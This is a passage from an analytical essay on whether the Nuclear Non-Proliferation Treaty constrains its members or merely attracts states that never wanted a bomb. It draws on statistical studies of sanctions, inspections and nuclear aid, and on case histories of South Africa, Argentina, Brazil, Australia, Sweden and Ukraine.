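Bressler doubts that even accurate and plentiful data would be enough to show whether the NPT constrains states, because governments choose whether to join. Some have no interest in a bomb and join gladly, since they get access to nuclear technology and avoid other countries' disapproval. Others plan to build one but join under pressure from allies, and then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions or force make a bomb impractical. In other countries, one government ratifies and a later one wants a bomb but is afraid to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans.

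All of these states look the same in a dataset. Asking them would not help, because each has a reason to say it never wanted a bomb, and other countries may doubt even those that are telling the truth. The ideal test would rerun history without the NPT to see which countries behaved differently. The next best would assign treaty membership by lottery. Neither is possible, so CSIS suggests the NPT's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question".

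That label is a little too strong. Angrist and Pischke use it for questions that not even an ideal experiment could answer, whereas Bressler describes two experiments that would answer this one, though nothing close to either has happened. Bressler accepts that somebody might yet find an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a state joins but has no other influence on whether it seeks a bomb. An unrelated political crisis that delayed a parliament's ratification by two years would be an example. Such delays are probably too short, and nuclear programmes too rare, for researchers to learn much from them.

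Some of the states in Bressler's account are also easier to study than others. Researchers could study how new leaders behaved after inheriting a commitment to the NPT, as Grieco and colleagues did with Article VIII. It is much harder to distinguish a state that gave up its plans under pressure from one that never had any. To make that distinction, CSIS recommends detailed historical studies of what governments wanted, but notes that historians also struggle to establish when programmes began and ended.

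### Effects on other states

Bressler's lottery experiment would measure the effect of joining the treaty, while the other experiment, rerunning history, would measure the effect of the treaty's existence. The two effects could differ greatly if one state's membership affects how other states behave, which statisticians call interference.

The table shows a hypothetical case. The figures are the percentages of states that start a weapons programme within a decade.

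| Situation | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty exists | 10 | 10 |
| The treaty restrains members and reassures outsiders | 4 | 7 |
| The treaty has no effect on members but makes a bomb more valuable to outsiders | 10 | 13 |

When the treaty exists, members are 3 points less likely than non-members to start a programme in both cases, so a researcher comparing the two groups would reach the same conclusion. But in one case the treaty has reduced proliferation by 6 points among members and 3 points among non-members, while in the other it has restrained nobody and made non-members more likely to start a programme. Non-members might, for example, find a bomb more valuable if their neighbours had all promised not to build one. A perfect correction for selection would not solve this problem, because the non-members' behaviour no longer shows what would have happened without the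 treaty.

Some evidence suggests that governments pay attention to one another's restraint. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. According to Kaplow, most of the 62 that replied would do so only if their neighbours did the same. He theorises that each member of the treaty will comply only if enough others do. Some would tolerate many cheats, while others would reconsider after one or two. Since nobody can be sure who is cheating, governments judge the treaty by its track record.

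Kaplow tested this on the non-nuclear members of the NPT from 1968 to 2010. He measured the track record as the number of members seeking weapons in a given year minus the number three years earlier. An increase of one roughly doubled the odds that a member had a weapons programme. The relationship remained after he allowed for wealth, nuclear assistance, recent wars, nuclear-armed allies and whether a rival was seeking a bomb.

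When the track record went from slightly improving to slightly worsening, states that already had a substantial risk of proliferating became about 25 percentage points more likely to have a programme. The change made almost no difference for most members, as one would expect of states that never wanted a bomb.

The simplest version of the model has 5,662 observations, but the evidence is thinner than that number implies. Every member faces the same track record in a given year, so there are really only 43 years to compare, and anything else that changed over those years could have influenced the result. In the 1990s, for example, no country started a new weapons programme and 51 countries joined the NPT. Kaplow sees one success leading to another, but the Cold War had also just ended. Documents provide some further evidence. Kaplow reports that a secret programme of studies began in Japan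 after China's 1964 nuclear test, and that a Japanese defence study of 1994–95 listed the harm from a breakdown of the nonproliferation regime among the drawbacks of building a bomb. The book chapter *Compliance* (2022), which develops the same theory, also relies on Japan's deliberations.

Governments can respond only to violations they know about, and many of those in the data were secret at the time. Kaplow therefore repeated the analysis assuming that some governments did not know about a programme in its first five years. In one version only states with a nuclear-armed ally knew early, in another only richer states did, and in a third states knew early only about programmes in their own region. The result held in each version. The assumptions are crude, but these checks make it less likely that the finding depends on governments having known what historians know now.

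A clean record is reassuring only if someone would have noticed a breach, and Kaplow found that the track record had no clear effect until about a quarter of members accepted full inspections. Members were also less likely to seek nuclear weapons when more of the other members accepted full inspections. He takes this as evidence that the treaty constrains states, since inspections of other countries should not matter to a state that would comply anyway. However, the coverage of inspections also grew over time, so this result again depends on separating the treaty's effect from everything else that changed.

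### Do members react differently from outsiders?

Kaplow compared members with non-members because rising violations might simply mean that the world is becoming more dangerous, in which case both groups should react. Members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek weapons when violations had recently been falling, but more than 25 points more likely when violations had been rising. He concludes that members were responding to the treaty's own performance.

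If this is right, no single figure can describe the effect of membership. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate would be an average over years when the effect was stronger and years when it was weaker. It would also leave out part of the benefit of restraining a member. If one breach encourages others, preventing it could stop several programmes, but a comparison of individual states would count only the restrained member's own programme.

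Still, the 25-point difference is hard to explain by a loss of confidence alone. A member that no longer trusts the treaty should be about as likely to seek a bomb as a similar state outside it. The states that joined may have had stronger motives for building one to begin with, which would fit Fuhrmann and Lupu's idea of self-binding.

Another is the way Kaplow counted violations. When he tries to explain a state's behaviour, his definition of the track record does not exclude that state's own violations. A member that starts a programme therefore adds one violation to the record in the same year, whereas a non-member that does so leaves it unchanged. This would link the record to members' behaviour, but not to non-members', even if no state was reacting to any other.

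Another of Kaplow's tests avoids this problem by counting only violations outside a state's own region, which excludes the state's own violations. He still found that members were more likely to seek weapons when the record was getting worse, which supports his general claim that members respond to the record. But he does not report the same test for the comparison with non-members, so the 10-point and 25-point figures are less secure. In the version published in 2022, Kaplow again finds that members are more likely to pursue weapons when there have been more violations recently.

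### Starting a programme and giving one up

A treaty might discourage states from starting weapons programmes without making them any more likely to end one. Most studies cannot show this, because they measure only whether a state had a programme or when it began. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, used a multistate model, which separately estimates the chance of each move between stages, whether starting a programme, acquiring a weapon or reversing course.

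Mattiacci and Jones found that the nonproliferation regime makes states without a programme less likely to start one or acquire a weapon, but makes states that already have a programme less likely to give it up. The technical ability to build a bomb made states more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to reverse course, which Mattiacci and Jones attribute to it being easier for these states to start again later.

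One possible explanation for the regime result is that membership makes it harder for some governments to end a secret programme. A member that stops may have to either admit that it broke the treaty or keep hiding the evidence, while a non-member can stop without confessing to a breach.

Selection could also produce this pattern. Suppose that without a treaty, 15 half-hearted states and five determined ones would start programmes. Twelve of the half-hearted states and one of the determined states later give up, so the reversal rate is 65 per cent. Now suppose that a treaty stops all the half-hearted states from starting. One of the five determined states still gives up, so the rate falls to 20 per cent. The treaty's record on reversals looks worse because it prevented the programmes that were easiest to end, even though it made no programme harder to end.

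South Africa had to dismantle its nuclear weapons before it could join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and Argentina and Brazil also ended their programmes before they joined. If researchers use membership to measure involvement in the regime, they count all three reversals as decisions by outsiders, even if a wish to join contributed to them. The same problem arises with countries that lifted payment restrictions before accepting Article VIII. The finding that the regime discourages new programmes is therefore easier to accept than the finding that it prolongs old ones, although selection into membership could affect both.

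### Whether old estimates still apply

All of these studies estimate past relationships, which may since have changed. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models on data from one period at a time and tested how well they predicted behaviour in other periods. If the causes of proliferation had stayed the same, a model built on the early decades should have worked about as well for later ones. He found that the causes had shifted. The possible reasons he notes include easier access to nuclear technology, a different strategic environment and the creation of the nonproliferation regime after the nuclear age began.

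Fuhrmann and Lupu's data end in 2000, before North Korea left the NPT and Libya gave up its programme. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* warns that technical barriers are eroding and that more governments are debating whether they would be safer with a bomb. If so, an annual risk of 1.14 per cent is probably too low for a capable member with dangerous rivals today. The risk for non-members may also have risen, so a higher risk among members wouldn't show that membership makes less difference than it did.

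## Evidence on pressure and reward: effects that selection can hide

Outside pressure may have deterred some of the more than 150 states with no recorded nuclear weapons activity, as it did the lukewarm states in the 100-state example. A government that expected to lose American aid or troops could have dropped the idea of a bomb before starting any work on one.

### Sanctions and the programmes that never started

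The best evidence for a hidden effect of this kind concerns American sanctions. In the few years after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed laws that committed the United States to penalise countries taking certain steps towards a bomb. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that these laws made the threat of sanctions credible. He finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

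Miller counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions against existing programmes, of which three succeeded, or about 14 per cent. That rate makes the policy look like a failure, but it leaves out any states that the threat of sanctions deterred. In a roundtable on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), the reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann, who also co-wrote the matching study of the NPT, compares the problem to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, which leaves out drivers who slow down because they expect a fine they can't afford.

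Governments that depend heavily on the United States have the most to lose from sanctions, so they are the least likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. The governments that do start one have little to lose or want a bomb very badly. Sanctions therefore fall mostly on the countries where they are least likely to work.

Suppose 20 governments would build a bomb if nobody threatened them. Twelve depend on the United States and never start. The other eight start, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. The recorded success rate of sanctions is one in eight, although the threat and use of sanctions have stopped 13 of the 20 governments. If the threat had been less believable, some of the 12 might have started, suffered sanctions and then given up. The success rate would then have been higher even though the threat deterred fewer states.

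Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measured a country's dependence on the United States by their bilateral trade, the American aid it received and the American troops on its territory. If the threat of sanctions held states back, dependence should have reduced the chance of a weapons programme mainly after the threat became credible, and he found that it did. According to his Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. In a related doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes most of this decline to deterrence by sanctions.

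The theory also predicts that imposed sanctions should succeed when a government has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws existed and stopped under American pressure. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down when many countries joined in, which made the sanctions costlier than either had probably expected. These cases fit the theory, but they are very few, and a scholar who knew how they ended could have found some misjudgement in each. Sanctions give a government a reason to stop an existing programme only if it believes they will then be lifted, so Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief once a country agrees to a bargain.

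### Other explanations for the decline

American law changed at about the same time as the NPT came into force (1970) and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of nuclear equipment (1975). Miller compares the years before and after 1976, so Fuhrmann points out that the variable for the later years may reflect the effect of the treaty's existence. Adding another variable for the years after 1970 would not help much, because the two would overlap almost completely.

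In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. This is reasonable evidence that the treaty's existence did not deter outsiders, but it shows little about the effect of membership, because Pakistan never joined and the other three seem to have started before they ratified. His answer on export controls is better, because controls should have hampered every country that needed foreign equipment, yet the states that no longer started programmes were the ones aligned with the United States.

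Dependence is also hard to interpret. Washington can threaten to withdraw American troops, but those troops also protect the host country, which may want a bomb less as a result. The comparison over time partly addresses this problem. If protection alone explained the pattern, dependence should have restrained states about as well before 1976 as after it.

Another reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, doubts that the threat was as credible as Miller supposes. The Carter administration waived restrictions so that India could receive nuclear fuel, and Washington largely ignored Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller accepts these exceptions but argues that policy was still much stricter than in the early 1960s, when the United States rarely threatened sanctions. Both exceptions concerned programmes that already existed. A government considering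 a new one could have inferred that it too might be forgiven, but it could not have counted on being as useful to Washington as Pakistan was.

Evidence of what governments believed is mostly missing. Julia Macdonald notes that Miller tends to infer a threat's credibility from whether the target complied. Taiwan's leaders, for instance, might have believed the American threats but continued their nuclear programme because they expected to keep it secret or feared that the United States would abandon them anyway. Miller agrees that his book needed more documents from the target states, and cites the shortage of declassified papers and the languages involved as obstacles.

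Even if Miller is right, his finding does not show that the NPT constrains its members. A state that gives up on a bomb for fear of losing American aid might do so whether or not it has joined the treaty. In one of Miller's statistical models, membership and dependence on the United States each significantly reduced the odds of pursuit, but the result for membership could still reflect selection. The treaty and the threat of losing aid may also work together. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty makes sanctions easier to justify, particularly for countries other than the United States, because it sets out what states should and should not do.

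### Different terms for different states

Miller's theory is about which states respond to threats. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks how the treaty's sponsors would decide which states to reward and which to threaten. He treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer that wants other states to give up their right to a bomb, while giving each state no more than it must in return.

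In the model, each state has one local rival. A state that arms alone gains influence worth *z*, which the rival loses, and pays *c* to build the weapons. If both arm, neither gains influence and both pay *c*. Whatever the rival does, arming leaves a state better off by *z* − *c*, so without outside intervention both arm, even though both would prefer that neither did.

The sponsors can change this with a reward for members (*a*), a punishment for states that stay out (*d*) and a punishment for members caught cheating (*s*). A cheat has a probability *q* of escaping detection, in which case it keeps the reward. Two conditions must hold:

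- joining and complying must be at least as good as staying out and arming: *a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*
- complying must be at least as good as cheating: *a* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*

The sponsors use no more reward or punishment than necessary, so both conditions hold with equality. The reward is then *a* = *z* − *c* − *d*, and the punishment for cheating is *s* = *d* + (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*). Suppose that *c* is 2, *d* is 1 and inspectors catch half of all cheats. A state with a mild rivalry (*z* = 4) joins for a reward of 1 and needs a punishment of 3 to keep it from cheating. A state with a stronger rivalry (*z* = 7) needs a reward of 4 and a punishment of 6.

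Raising *d*, the punishment for outsiders, reduces the reward sponsors must offer but increases the penalty they need to deter cheating. Verdier explains that harsher punishment brings in states that want a bomb more, and these states are harder to keep from cheating once they join. He connects this to Downs and colleagues' argument that deep agreements need enforcement.

A treaty offers every member the same terms, which makes it easy to negotiate but wasteful. Suppose that 90 states would join for a reward of 1 and five would need 4. A treaty that gave everyone 4 would give the first 90 states 270 more than necessary, an excess Verdier calls the "agent surplus". The sponsors would give away much less if they wrote a treaty worth 1 and gave the five difficult states another 3 each in private deals. Those deals would total 15 and require five separate negotiations. A state with a very intense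 rivalry (*z* = 12) would need a reward of 9. If the sponsors value its restraint at only 8, they will leave it out and punish it.

States with low compliance costs therefore join on the common terms, those with moderate costs join after receiving private rewards or threats, and those with high costs stay out and suffer sanctions. Verdier's examples of low-cost states include Mexico and Senegal, which ratified early. He places America's allies in the middle group, because they had its protection and could lose it, and India among the outsiders. In the model, sponsors punish outsiders because other states join partly to avoid punishment, not because anyone expects the outsiders to change their minds. Sanctions are thus visible mainly where they have failed, as in Miller's data.

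The model assumes that everyone knows how much each state wants a bomb. In its equilibrium every member complies, so it cannot account for the members that cheated. It also treats the sponsors as a single player, so it does not explain why Washington and Moscow would apply pressure jointly.

### Evidence from ratification dates

Verdier tested parts of the theory by studying how quickly states ratified the NPT. He used a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic of a state changes its chance of ratifying at a given time if it has not already done so. His preferred version covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified.

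| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbour | 41 per cent lower |
| Formal defence guarantee from a superpower, outside the Rio Pact | 71 per cent higher |
| Much more American aid per person (one standard deviation) | 4 per cent higher |
| Much higher income per person (one standard deviation) | 35 per cent lower |
| Much larger population (one standard deviation) | 23 per cent lower |

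States with rivals joined later, as did rich or populous states that could more easily afford a bomb. States under a superpower's protection joined sooner. The model predicts this pattern, which is good evidence that the order in which states joined depended on how much they were giving up. The number of countries that had already ratified made no noticeable difference to when a state joined, which counts against the idea that governments joined mainly to conform.

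The evidence that rewards persuaded states to join is weaker. Defence guarantees had no significant effect until Verdier allowed for the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries whose members were slow to ratify. He has no firm explanation for that exception. The effect of American aid had the wrong sign until he dropped a variable for democracy, and even then he calls it "puny". NATO is also almost 20 years older than the NPT, so the United States cannot have created it to reward states for signing, although it could have threatened to withdraw its protection. An ally that felt safe might also have joined early simply because it didn't want a bomb.

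Verdier also found that states ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He attributes this to a collapse in enforcement. Nuclear suppliers disagreed over exports, their group did not meet for 13 years, and inspections stayed weak. Ratifications picked up after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme and the suppliers began to cooperate again. But the Cold War ended at almost the same time, and several governments that had refused to join lost power around then, so these changes could also explain the timing.

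Verdier's slump begins almost exactly when Miller thinks the threat of American sanctions became credible. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different states. American threats could have restrained countries that relied on the United States while the treaty's common terms, which depended on export controls and inspections, were becoming less effective for everyone else. This would also explain why Libya, Iraq and other states outside the American sphere were cheating in those years while America's allies started no new weapons programs.

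### What an average over all members misses

If the sponsors behave as Verdier describes, rewards and threats change the behaviour of only a minority of states. Suppose 35 of 50 states never wanted a bomb and get nothing beyond the treaty's ordinary terms. Ten states with a moderate interest in a bomb receive private deals, which cut the number that build one from eight to one. Five determined states face sanctions and build anyway.

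The private deals have reduced the share of middling states that build a bomb by 70 percentage points, but the average reduction across all 50 states is only 14 points. A simple comparison would be even more misleading. One in ten states with a private deal builds a bomb, while none of the 35 without special treatment does, so the deals appear to encourage proliferation. All five punished states build one, so punishment appears to encourage it even more. Both impressions come from how the sponsors chose which states to reward and punish.

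A sensible test would therefore compare states that were about equally tempted by a bomb but received different treatment. Verdier's test does this only in part, by holding rivalry, wealth and size constant. It doesn't check whether private deals were most common among the states in the middle, the model's most distinctive prediction.

Separating the treaty's effect from that of the deals around it can also mislead. Jo and Gartzke found that defence guarantees reduced the chance of a weapons programme but that the number of NPT members did not, and they concluded that international agreements had little power to transform state behaviour. Verdier objects that the guarantees are part of the same regime. His objection is strong if the superpowers used their protection to get allies to sign, but much weaker for guarantees that would have existed without the NPT.

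### Nuclear aid and the states that ask for it

The treaty promises technical help as a reward, and the most widely available source of it is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) compared data on the programme's projects since 1972 with states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to seek them. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and includes enrichment and reprocessing, which can also produce material for a bomb. Brown and Kaplow argue that the link arises because some of this help makes a weapons programme cheaper.

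Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing the journal issue in which the study appeared, say it demonstrates that the aid makes proliferation more likely. That goes further than the evidence allows. A government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb has good reason to ask for help with these technologies, since civil projects train the people it would need. Aid would then be more common among future proliferators even if it had no effect on their plans.

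Both explanations predict the link with the fuel cycle, so the link does not show which is right. Dates could help a little. If a government decided to seek weapons before it asked for a project, the project cannot have caused the decision. A better test would compare governments that received help with those that asked for the same help but missed out for some unrelated reason, such as a shortage of funds.

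Selection could even make a useful reward look harmful. If the IAEA's leading members steer aid towards states that need persuading not to build a bomb, potential proliferators will be more common among recipients than among other countries. Even if the aid dissuades some of them, recipients might still have more weapons programmes than other countries.

Nuclear technology may still be a poor reward for restraint. In Verdier's equation, the reward a state needs is *z* − *c* − *d*, so anything that lowers *c*, the cost of building a bomb, raises the required reward by the same amount. If technical help is worth 3 to a government but also lowers *c* by 2, its net value as an inducement is only 1. A defence guarantee doesn't have this drawback, and Gartzke and Kroenig report that such guarantees reduce states' incentives to build their own weapons.

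Researchers disagree even about whether civil nuclear aid brings states closer to a bomb. Hymans (2011) argues that it may often hamper the growth of developing countries' weapons capacity, and uses Yugoslavia under Tito as a case study. Brown and Kaplow studied whether states seek weapons, not how competently they do it, so Hymans's argument doesn't directly contradict theirs. Civil nuclear aid might encourage a government to try for a bomb and also make it less likely to succeed.

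### Never interested, or put off by the price

Seeing how states respond when the penalties for seeking a bomb change would help distinguish those that never wanted one from those that the penalties dissuaded. If the threat of sanctions faded, a state that had held back because of it should begin to keep its options open, while an uninterested state should carry on as before. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's military, economic and civil nuclear strength, and to a domestic consensus that made its promises credible, all of which can weaken.

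But a weaker American commitment would also leave allies less safe, as Macdonald observes. An ally that began to consider a bomb might have wanted one all along, or might have started wanting one when its protector became unreliable. The loss of Soviet protection is no clearer a test. Verdier links it to faster nuclear work in North Korea, Iraq and Iran, but if those programmes were already under way, their acceleration is not evidence that pressure had been hiding a wish for weapons. The best test would be a change in the penalty for seeking a bomb that did not affect the state's security. The American laws of the 1970s come closest to this, which is the main reason to take Miller's result seriously.

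A state's other choices can also help show whether it was deterred from building a bomb or never wanted one. A deterred government may still invest in some of the means to build one later. It might want its own enrichment plant even when imported fuel would be cheaper, or resist inspections that would be little burden to it. An uninterested government has less reason to do either, although it might do so for energy independence or commercial secrecy.

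Private papers are better evidence, especially those written before a decision and not meant for foreign readers. If ministers discussed a bomb and rejected it because they would lose American reactor fuel, the penalty mattered. If they had the means and a dangerous neighbour but thought a bomb would be useless even without foreign penalties, the penalties probably didn't matter. If officials knew the penalty so well that nobody raised the subject, the only clue to what the state wanted might be the behaviour of a similar state that did not face the same threat.

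## Case histories of what states wanted before and after joining

Historians studying a single country can use dated papers in which officials told one another what they wanted, which statistical studies lack. Even so, few such histories can separate constraint from screening, because the evidence has to meet several conditions at once. Historians need to know what the government intended before it joined. The temptation to build a bomb must have grown later, since a state that never felt tempted would have complied anyway. The country must also have been able to build one, and there must be some record of whether its leaders held back because of the treaty or for other reasons.

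Most scholars who have studied individual countries give the NPT a modest role. In work from the years before the 1995 extension, summarised by Potter, Lawrence Scheinman concluded that other factors, including domestic politics, technical limits, relations with particular countries and political costs, could explain virtually every national decision about joining the treaty or acquiring weapons. The treaty may still have mattered. When several reasons favour the same decision, each may seem sufficient on its own, and some of the political costs of a bomb may exist because of the treaty. Scheinman called the NPT necessary but not sufficient for nonproliferation.

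The order of events is the easiest to establish. The table gives the main turning point in each country's weapons policy and the year it ratified or acceded to the NPT.

| Country | Turning point in weapons policy | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1990: the president orders the dismantling of its bombs | 1991 |
| Argentina | 1990–91: joint renunciation with Brazil | 1995 |
| Brazil | 1990–91: joint renunciation with Argentina | 1998 |
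| Sweden | 1968: the government gives up the option of a bomb | 1970 |
| Australia | 1971: the government shelves a reactor that could have supplied plutonium | 1973 |
| Ukraine | 1994: the government agrees to send Soviet warheads to Russia | 1994 |
| South Korea | 1976: the government suspends its weapons programme | 1975 |
| Libya | 2003: the government renounces its weapons programme | 1975 |
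| Iraq | 1991: defeat in war exposes its weapons programme | 1969 |

When a state changes course before joining, that suggests screening but does not prove it, because the government may have done so to qualify for membership. Von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins over the same problem in the case of Article VIII.

### Policy first, treaty afterwards

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, and by 1989 the country had six bombs and part of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that September, and in February 1990 he ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk first told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

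By 1990 most of South Africa's reasons for having nuclear weapons had gone. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under a 1988 agreement, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end apartheid and the isolation it had brought. He told parliament that the deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to the country's foreign relations. South Africa is an almost pure case of screening, because it stayed outside the treaty for 21 years, including all the years in which it wanted a bomb, and joined once it no longer did.

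The treaty may still have influenced how South Africa disarmed. Officials planned the dismantling as a step towards accession, and membership gave them a recognised way to prove that the bombs were gone, because IAEA inspectors could then check the country's uranium and its production records. A government that only announced it had destroyed a secret arsenal might not have been believed. But the treaty constrained South Africa only if the wish to join changed the decision to disarm, and de Klerk's explanation suggests that he would have wanted to be rid of the weapons anyway.

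Argentina and Brazil took longer to join. Both refused to join the NPT for decades, arguing that it discriminated between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and both developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Historians disagree about whether either government ever intended to build a bomb. Hymans argues that Argentina's leaders wanted technological independence and prestige, not weapons. American officials at the time thought outside pressure would have little effect on Brazil. The pressure seems to have brought the two neighbours closer together, since both resented it.

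Civilian presidents replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. They began nuclear talks and then invited each other to sensitive plants. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft at a Brazilian air base that appeared to be meant for nuclear tests. In 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities and accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

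By then the treaty required almost nothing of them that they had not already accepted, so its depth for these two members was close to zero. Mutual inspection under their 1991 agreements, however, reassured each government that the other was not building a bomb, and it would have made a secret programme much harder to hide. If a future president of either country had been tempted to build a bomb, those agreements would have been a constraint before the NPT was.

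### Australia after India's test

Australia is a better candidate for constraint, because some of its leaders had wanted at least the option of a bomb. In the late 1950s it asked Britain about buying nuclear weapons. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, disliked the NPT, and his government signed it in 1970 with reservations that left ratification in doubt. His government was also planning a power reactor at Jervis Bay, south of Sydney. Many years later, Gorton acknowledged that the reactor had appealed partly because it could have supplied plutonium for a bomb.

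Gorton's successor, William McMahon, shelved the reactor in 1971. Labor won the December 1972 election, and Gough Whitlam's new government ratified the treaty in January 1973. India tested a nuclear device sixteen months later. The Liberals, who had resisted ratification, returned to power late in 1975. They kept Australia in the treaty and announced in 1977 that Australia would sell uranium to non-nuclear countries only if those countries were members.

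On a favourable reading, this is the same kind of evidence that Grieco and colleagues found for Article VIII. One government made the commitment, and the policy did not change when a less sympathetic party inherited it, even though a nuclear test in Asia had given Australia a new reason for doubt. The treaty may also have had an influence earlier, because ministries had to take sides on whether to sign, with diplomats mostly in favour and the head of the atomic energy commission against. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Potter cites, the NPT can strengthen officials who oppose nuclear weapons. A diplomat who wanted to stop the Jervis Bay reactor could argue about a specific treaty as well as about what Australia might want in twenty years.

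The rival reading is that the treaty had very little left to restrain in Australia. McMahon dropped the reactor before ratification, largely because of its cost. Gorton's enthusiasm was unusual even in his own party, which fits Hymans's view that a bomb programme depends on a rare type of leader. India's 1974 test showed that another state could build a nuclear explosive, but it hardly made Australia less safe. India was distant and fairly friendly, and Australian planners had worried much more about China and Indonesia, and about whether Britain and the United States would stay in the region. By 1974 Indonesia had been under a pro-Western government for years and the American alliance was intact.

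This second reading seems to me the more natural one on the dates alone, but dates cannot settle it.

The cabinet papers from the months after May 1974 matter more. If ministers considered reviving the plutonium option and dropped it because Australia had ratified, the treaty constrained them. If nobody raised the idea, Australia is a case of screening, though it changed its mind unusually late.

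### Sweden and the treaty it helped to negotiate

Sweden came closer to building a bomb than Australia did. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in the 1950s the head of the armed forces openly asked for them. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and at the end of the decade they compromised by postponing the decision and allowing research into protection against nuclear attack. That research also taught scientists a good deal about how to make a weapon. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. The last weapons-related research ended in 1972.

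Cost explains much of Sweden's decision not to build a bomb. A bomb would have competed with fighter aircraft for the same budget, and by the mid-1960s the armed forces had lost enthusiasm for it. Public opposition had grown, and many officers expected that the United States would not let the Soviet Union conquer Sweden, despite Sweden's formal neutrality. All of this came before the treaty opened for signature, so the simplest reading is that Sweden joined because it had already decided against a bomb.

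But the negotiations began long before 1968, and Sweden took part in them. In 1961 its foreign minister, Östen Undén, proposed a club of states that would renounce nuclear weapons together. His proposal led to the UN Secretary-General's inquiry of 1962, in which most governments made their own restraint conditional on their neighbours'. Swedish diplomats then spent years in Geneva working on disarmament. The Swedish government had deliberately kept its decision open, and the growing likelihood of a treaty gave it a reason to expect fewer nuclear neighbours and to keep waiting. This would be an effect of the treaty, or of the expectation of one, and a comparison of Sweden before and after 1970 would miss it.

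In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Swedish naval base at Karlskrona, and Swedish investigators concluded that it was probably carrying nuclear weapons. The government improved its defences against submarines but did not reconsider building a bomb. By then the specialists had dispersed and the laboratories had closed, so restarting would have taken years. According to Potter, Maria Rost Rublee's work on Japan and Egypt describes how treaty commitments "grew legs" as governments built offices and budgets around them. In Sweden, the loss of the people and equipment needed to build a bomb may have mattered more. If the treaty hastened that loss, it constrained governments that never had to think about it, but it deserves little credit if the loss was due to the budget.

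### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles right away, but its engineers might eventually have found a way to do so.

Ukraine's leaders changed their position repeatedly, so it is hard to tell what they wanted. In July 1990, before independence, parliament declared that Ukraine would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. In May 1992 the government promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state as soon as possible. By November 1993 parliament was attaching conditions to disarmament and declaring that this promise did not bind it. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that the warheads in Ukraine would go to Russia in return for reactor fuel and other compensation. Ukraine joined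 the NPT in December 1994, on the same day that Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave assurances about Ukraine's borders and security. The last warheads left in 1996.

Potter concludes that the NPT was only a secondary influence on Ukraine's decision to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine's leaders saw the main dangers as economic collapse and a separatist movement in Crimea, and a nuclear arsenal would have helped with neither. They also understood that their access to foreign money and technology depended on giving the weapons up. In his account, rewards and pressure influenced the decision more than any legal commitment did.

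The treaty did, however, determine what the parties were bargaining about. Because of its 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, Ukraine could not join and keep the warheads, even temporarily. Keeping them would have meant staying outside the treaty with India, Israel and Pakistan when, as a new state, it badly needed recognition and loans. Without the NPT, Washington could still have offered money for the warheads, but it would have been asking Ukraine to give up weapons that Russia, the other main heir to the Soviet arsenal, could keep. The treaty gave that unequal demand a legal basis. Nobody can say how much this lowered the price.

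Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion in 2022 gave Ukraine one of the strongest reasons any member has had to regret joining the NPT, yet Ukraine has stayed in. This is a poor test of whether the treaty constrains states, because a Ukrainian government that cared nothing for the NPT would have had good reason to behave in the same way. Ukraine has depended on Western weapons and money throughout the war, and it has no established industry for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

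### Members that kept trying

Iraq, Libya and South Korea all pursued nuclear weapons while members of the NPT. Each is a failure of screening, since the state either wanted a bomb when it joined or came to want one later. It is less clear whether they are also complete failures of constraint.

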